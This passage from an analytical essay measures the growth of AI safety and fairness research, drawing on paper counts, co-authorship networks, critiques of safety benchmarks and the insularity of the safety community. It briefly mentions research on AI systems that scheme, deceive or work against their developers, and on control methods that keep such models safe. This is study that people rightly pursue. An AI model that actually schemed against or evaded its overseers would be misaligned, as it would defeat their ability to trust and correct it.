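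Shah's group differs from these samples because half of it consists of the best-paid researchers in industry, many of whom now work at the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". This difference could matter a great deal. In 2020, one forecaster in the Ought thread lowered an estimate, assuming that people in industry would be less concerned than academics. The interviews and letters of 2025 and 2026 suggest that people at the leading companies are now more concerned than academics.

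If everyone passes the first test, and 70% of the industry half and 30% of the academic half pass the other two, then exactly 50% of the whole group passes all three. These percentages are not absurd, but they don't come from data. In 2023 the combined share was very probably still short of a majority. By late 2026 the industry half may well have a majority while the academic half does not, and the combined share could be above or below 50%. Shah's median date for a majority was about 2040, but on this evidence it is likely to come considerably sooner, if it hasn't already.

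Somebody could find out with fairly little effort. For their 2012–2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most cited people in AI. They warned in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but 29 did. Interviewing a random 200 of Shah's 2,000 would be slower than sending a questionnaire, but it would test understanding as well as opinion. Repeating the interviews with the same people each year would show who changed their mind first.

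## How large and how connected safety and fairness research are today

About one in twelve papers at the main machine-learning conferences of 2026 was about AI safety, up from one in 300 in 2019. Most of the recent papers have no known link to a safety organisation, so research on the topic has spread well beyond the specialists. It is less clear how much contact safety researchers have with fairness researchers, or whether papers on other subjects have changed.

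### Counting the papers

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or security. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms matched 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of these papers, keeping the 6,442 whose main subject was safety or ethics. Ethics here includes privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI as well as fairness.

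Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms and 2,959 only ethics terms, so each group made up just under 3% of the whole collection. The other 609 matched both.

The specialist conferences published only 1,603 papers, but 91% of them passed both filters. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2,046 of 33,985 papers (6.0%) passed, counting safety and ethics together. That is close to the 6.3% for the whole collection, but the balance between the two subjects is probably different. If all the relevant papers from the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, matched only ethics terms, ethics-only papers would make up 1.6% of the papers everywhere else.

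The search also misses some ethics papers. In a test on 75 known safety papers and 75 known ethics papers, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied many of the search terms, so the search probably finds a smaller share of papers in practice.

The growth is recent, which a six-year average does not show. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It put ethics and fairness in a separate category, so the table covers only safety.

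| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share grew more than fivefold in the three years after 2023. That is far more than prizewinning topics gained in ten years, so prestige is unlikely to be the main cause. ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023 both came shortly before the steepest rise, so these counts can't separate their effects.

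Across all years, 657 papers were about interpretability and 457 were about alignment training, together nearly half the total. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Most of this research is about understanding models or making them behave as intended, and very little directly addresses a system that works against its developers.

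### Why other estimates differ

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives a much lower figure, even though it defines safety more broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the definition includes explainability and unwanted bias. But it leaves out most policy research, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would apparently not count.

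The share is lower mainly because ETO compares safety with a much larger body of work. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, the total is more than two million, and the main machine-learning conferences contribute a tiny part of it. Many of the other articles apply AI to another subject. Medicine alone accounts for roughly 10% of English-language AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Someone who uses a standard model to read X-rays may have little reason to write about AI safety. ETO's estimate also stops in 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

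Stanford HAI's flat share of about 8% for all responsible-AI research is harder to reconcile with the table. If safety alone had 6.1% and fairness about 2%, that would leave no room for privacy. Stanford's keyword search probably misses many papers on training and interpreting language models that the LessWrong analysis counts as safety. Attention to these concerns can therefore appear to have stagnated or soared, depending on which series someone cites.

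Safety research is hard to measure partly because researchers disagree about what it is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on bias and privacy. They think the boundary matters because it influences whose work researchers read and which experts governments consult. Their definition would put nearly all of the 6,442 papers in one field, so, like the combined subject labels at conferences, it can't be used to measure safety and fairness research separately.

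### Who writes the papers

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong analysis had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) had one. The analysis misses roughly a tenth of affiliations and its list of organisations is incomplete, but neither gap is likely to account for the other 804 papers. The number of papers with such a link has grown since 2019, but the number without one has grown much faster.

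Many of the people who publish on safety or ethics may not stay in the field. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people named on safety or ethics papers at twelve conferences, 78% of them on only one paper. Some were students who had just started, and others may have published their next paper elsewhere. But a topic can grow quickly through one-off contributions without gaining nearly as many people who know it well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of only 620 full-time technical staff at safety organisations.

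### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller then studied co-authorship. They labelled the 4,564 authors with at least two papers according to the terms in those papers, and linked any two who had written together. Homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label, was 83.1%. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

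These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen coauthors without regard to these labels, only about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed within a group, instead of 83.

Some of this gap is an artefact of the method. An author's label depends on their papers, and coauthors have at least one paper in common, so they tend to get the same label even if neither prefers one subject. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, tosses a coin to choose the subject of each, and takes the label of the majority. Two researchers who wrote one of those papers together will have the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two who have no paper in common. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling breaks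 the connection between papers and labels, so it cannot correct for this.

The safety and fairness labels also overlap. The list of safety terms includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about fairness, and just over half of the authors in the network had used both kinds of term. The three percentages fit together only if there are two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of these authors to one group. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work on only one of the subjects.

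The study is best known for the claim that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the two groups, but its detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most coauthors lie on 88.1% of the shortest coauthorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4%. These authors connect researchers throughout the network, so they are not unusually important for links between safety and ethics.

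Judged by the distance between researchers, the divide seems considerably narrower than one would conclude from the 83.1% figure. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs in five steps or fewer, compared with the 21.5% they would expect by chance. The share was higher for pairs of safety researchers (23.6%) but lower for pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%). Safety and ethics researchers probably still work together less than they would if the subject made no difference.

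Coauthorship also doesn't measure what people learn from each other's papers. A safety researcher can adopt a method from a FAccT paper without meeting its inventor, and two coauthors on a large project may hardly have spoken to each other.

### Problems in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* to see whether the two groups study the same things. The ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and most of the safety papers came from 35 laboratories and other organisations. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

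They found seven areas of risk that both groups study:

- models that nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about data
- changes in the data a system meets
- malicious use

The two groups often study different aspects of the same problem. For example, in work on distributional shift, safety researchers usually ask whether a model still performs well on unfamiliar data, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. A hospital using a model trained on another hospital's patients needs to know whether it performs well and is fair for its own patients.

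The remedies also overlap. Both groups look for ways to learn what people value and build it into a system, and both test models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. But safety researchers almost never involve the people affected by a system in designing it, though ethics researchers often do. The ethics papers did not study ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

Safety and ethics papers have become more similar in language over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose sound alike. Their sample also leaves out most of the newcomers to safety, since it draws heavily on established organisations. The overlap suggests that the two groups could help each other, but it doesn't show that they do, because people can work on the same problem without reading each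 other's papers.

### Have ordinary papers changed?

More than nine papers in ten are still about something other than safety or fairness, so a concern could also spread by changing what their authors consider good research. "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examines these standards in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team noted every quality that a paper presented as a merit of its work. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team annotated more than 3,500 sentences, and agreement between coders was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

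Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites an early version of the study, which found this value in 87% of the papers. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how the work might do harm.

The newest papers in that sample came out a year before NeurIPS first required impact statements, so the study is a good description of the field before the rule but not of what changed afterwards. In 2021, when a separate statement was no longer compulsory, about a third of NeurIPS papers still discussed social impact. That is far more than 1%, but the two samples are quite different and the conference was still asking authors about social impact. An author can also add a paragraph on misuse and still judge the work entirely by its performance.

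*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) is the closest thing to a larger repetition. It tested automatic ways of recognising ten values, and simple word lists beat prompted language models on at least five of them. Its collection of 226,600 papers from 2013 to 2022 is large enough to follow changes from year to year. But a program that reads only abstracts will miss most discussions of harm, which tend to come at the end of a paper, and the collection ends just as safety research begins to grow quickly.

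### When a safety score measures general ability

Machine-learning researchers value performance highly, so they naturally score safety too. The score may rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called it "safetywashing" when people present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

They first collected many models' results on general tests, such as exams and mathematics problems. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of results that best accounted for the differences between models. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. The usual measure of this is the rank correlation

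ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both measures, except that two neighbours have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A benchmark with a correlation that high says little about a model that its general ability would not already have told us.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some tests of social bias had much lower correlations, so a developer can't count on a more capable model being less prejudiced.

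A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general ability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may mislead people less, and its users benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlation is measured across different models, so it can't show whether a particular safety method works. To test that, researchers need to apply the method to one model and see whether its safety score improves while its general ability stays the same.

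The criticism is still serious for anyone counting papers. Some papers in the safety category may describe work that companies would have done anyway to improve their products. Nobody knows how many, because a classifier based on titles and abstracts relies on how authors present their work.

### A community with its own institutions

Safety specialists have also limited their influence by keeping to themselves. Many came to the subject through student groups, online forums and career advice connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Others came through prize competitions and forecasting projects. By the time these recruits start doing research, they may already share friends, reading and funders.

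Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the extent of this separation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Safety researchers often publish first on LessWrong or a related forum where new members need the trust of existing ones. In 2023 David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

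This harms the research. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability research ignore their literature and rediscover its methods. Other critics compare research on scheming with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted a result tended to see it. These critics take the risk seriously but worry that a small group of people who often write papers together will too readily confirm each other's fears. A cascade can start more easily in such a group because its members see many of each other's conclusions and few outside objections.

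Defenders of the separate institutions argue that they made the work possible. Most academics considered alignment a fringe subject until recently, and government agencies had little interest in funding it. Universities could not afford the computing power for the largest models. Company staff could study such models but increasingly needed permission to publish. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Independent nonprofits offered more freedom than the companies and moved faster than the universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the current pace of AI development.

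This defence is convincing for the early years, when professors were telling students not to work on alignment. It is weaker now because, as the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer, academia has no shortage of students who want to work on it. The need for speed justifies posting a result online immediately, but not keeping it from outside reviewers afterwards.

Safety has become a large research topic despite its insularity, with most of the growth coming from outsiders. The insularity may have influenced which parts of the subject they took up. Interpretability and alignment training, the two largest topics at the conferences, are useful to anyone who builds language models. Control and scheming are much closer to what specialists fear most, but they barely appear there. Specialists publish a lot of that work on forums and in reports, so the conference counts understate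 how much of it exists, but a researcher who reads only conference papers would come across little of it.
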